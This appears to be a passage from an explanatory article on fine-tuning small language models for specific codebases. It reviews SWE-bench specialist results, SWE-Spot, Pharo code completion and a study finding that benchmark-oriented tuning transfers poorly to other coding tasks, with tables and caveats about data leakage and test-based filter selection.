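Companies may care more about their own code than about a general benchmark. To simulate this, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-32B on three projects that supply many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks: Django, the algebra library SymPy and the documentation tool Sphinx. They trained each copy on 8,000 sessions from one project, for about $1,300. The teacher model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters.

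The researchers tried training on all the sessions, on only those with patches of at most 40 lines, and on the subset of those without long tool outputs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The last two columns come from tests with the 64,000-token limit.

| Project (tasks) | Tuned, no filter | Tuned, best filter | Teacher | Tuned, longer sessions | Teacher, longer sessions |
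|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 49.9 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| SymPy (75) | 46.7 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Sphinx (44) | 32.3 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

With the best filter, the tuned models beat their teacher by about two tasks each on Django and SymPy, and trailed it by about three on Sphinx. The best filter differed between projects, and the published comparison uses whichever one gave the highest benchmark score on each. A company whose private code has no benchmark couldn't choose a filter this way. Without a filter, the teacher scored higher on all three projects. It also scored higher on all three when sessions could be longer, which the researchers attribute to having trained the small models only on shorter ones.

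Shen and colleagues tested whether project-specific data mattered by training a model on 10,000 sessions from other projects. It scored 45.6% on Django, nearly 7 points below the Django specialist. On SymPy it scored 48.9%, the same as the teacher and only about two tasks behind the SymPy specialist. The case for specialisation is therefore strong for Django and weak for SymPy. In their own statistical review, the researchers express high confidence that specialised data beats general data, but low confidence that the small model matches its teacher.

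The small model may also have seen fixes for some of the test issues during training. The researchers chose the training tasks without using the test issues or their solutions, but they generated sessions from five snapshots of each project, spread evenly over the years that the test issues cover. A snapshot taken after developers fixed an issue contains the repaired code. Specialisation is meant to teach the model the project's code, but a company cannot train on fixes that its developers have not written yet.

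These scores also don't show how the specialists would do on other projects, because each was tested only on its own project. The researchers note that the three projects are public and probably in the base model's training data, and that they had no truly private codebase to test the method on.

### Tests on later code

In *SWE-Spot*, Peng, Saebo and colleagues (2026) dealt with the timing problem by training only on project knowledge from before 2021 and testing on later tasks. They tuned Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on 8,000 sessions per project from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these sessions, Gemini explained the code's design, wrote missing functions, fixed old bugs that the researchers had put back, and wrote tests for those bugs.

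The specialists solved 19.3% of 231 later issues across seven projects, compared with 3.3% for the untuned model and 21.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They also did about as well as GPT-4.1-mini at writing tests and adding features. However, GPT-4.1-mini is a cheap commercial model, not a frontier one. The base model came out in 2025, so its pre-training data may have included the later fixes, although that can't explain the gain from tuning.

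To see what a specialist loses elsewhere, Peng and colleagues tested differently trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on issues from three projects. These are the percentages solved:

| Training data | Django | Matplotlib | SymPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes from many other projects | 17.5 | 11.5 | 21.2 |
| Django only | 24.3 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| One specialist per project | 24.3 | 19.8 | 25.8 |
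| All three projects together | 26.0 | 11.5 | 28.8 |

The Django specialist solved about eight more Django issues than the broadly trained model, but fewer than half as many SymPy issues. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 118 Django, 32 Matplotlib and 22 SymPy issues, so the SymPy gap is fewer than three issues per run. Even so, the result is a good reason not to expect a specialist's score to carry over to another project.

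The Django specialist had learned more than how to find the code that needed changing. When the researchers told the broadly trained model which files and functions to change, its Django score rose only to 19.2%, 5 percentage points below what the specialist scored without that help.

In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) tuned small models to complete code in Pharo, a programming language with about 2,000 public projects on GitHub, compared with 26 million for Python. They trained the models on 387,159 short pieces of Pharo code, then had them fill gaps in code. The table compares their 7-billion-parameter model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger commercial model. The first four rows show the percentage of gaps filled with code that passed the tests, and the last shows similarity to the developer's code on a scale of 0 to 100.

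| Test | Tuned 7B model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ in Pharo, gap is a complete expression | 89.0 | 95.1 |
| Exercism exercises, gap is a complete expression | 85.8 | 91.8 |
| HumanEval+ in Pharo, gap starts at a random point | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| Exercism exercises, gap starts at a random point | 43.0 | 41.1 |
| 2,185 gaps from projects created after June 2024 | 76.0 | 83.0 |

The small model was slightly ahead when the gap began at a random point, which Kier and colleagues consider closer to how programmers use completion. It was 6 points behind on complete expressions and 7 behind on the newer projects. Sonnet's training data may include some of those projects, since Sonnet came out more than a year after the cutoff date. The similarity measure is also imperfect because a different completion can work just as well. The small model is still close enough to be useful. A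 3-billion-parameter version did nearly as well on most of these tests and responded in less than a second on the researchers' own machines, without sending code to an outside company.

### Does training on one task help with others?

Shen and colleagues tested SERA only on SWE-bench Verified. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training for this benchmark improves other coding skills, using seven open models that other teams had tuned to fix repository issues. Three of its tests are built from 359 Django methods: write a method from its description, complete the second half of a method, and repair a broken method using an error report. A fourth uses 341 LiveCodeBench problems added after October 1, 2024. Each model had one attempt per problem. The table shows how many points each model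 gained or lost compared with the model it was tuned from. The SWE-bench figures come from the original reports.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
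| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

All seven fine-tuned models had improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified, where almost half the tasks come from Django. On the other tests, they got worse in 18 of 28 comparisons. Some of the largest drops occurred because OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The other five models got worse in 11 comparisons and better in 9, mostly by small amounts. This looks more like the SWE-bench gains failing to transfer to other tests than like fine-tuning making the models worse in general.

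Six of the seven models got slightly better at writing methods, but six got worse at completing them and six at repairing them. The decline in repair is surprising for models trained to fix bugs. It may be because Shibaev and colleagues gave the models no harness, so they couldn't search the project or run tests as they had in training. The benchmark gains don't carry over to working without these tools, but an agent that has them might do better.

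Shibaev and colleagues also found that training a model for one task could make it worse at another, in this case with models they tuned themselves. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to complete Django methods raised its completion score from 60.2% to 74.7% but cut its repair score from 47.4% to 24.5%.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning need not weaken a model's other skills. *SWE-Swiss* (2026) tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on several parts of the bug-fixing process, then applies reinforcement learning based on test results. It reports 60.2% on SWE-bench Verified and strong results on other common benchmarks. Shen and colleagues list the model at 45.0%, probably for a single attempt. DeepSWE-Preview, the only model in the table above with more gains than losses outside SWE-bench, was also trained with reinforcement learning. This method may preserve other skills better than imitating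 a teacher model does, but DeepSWE-Preview also started from a different base model, so this one example can't settle the question.

None of this evidence shows a small tuned model matching a frontier model in general. Shen and colleagues write that any team can cheaply build a specialist that "outperforms frontier systems on their own codebase", but they tested their specialists only on public code and compared them only with other open models. Dettmers, a co-author, makes a similar promise about private code in his account of the project, but he also writes that a 32-billion-parameter model "will not give you frontier performance right now".
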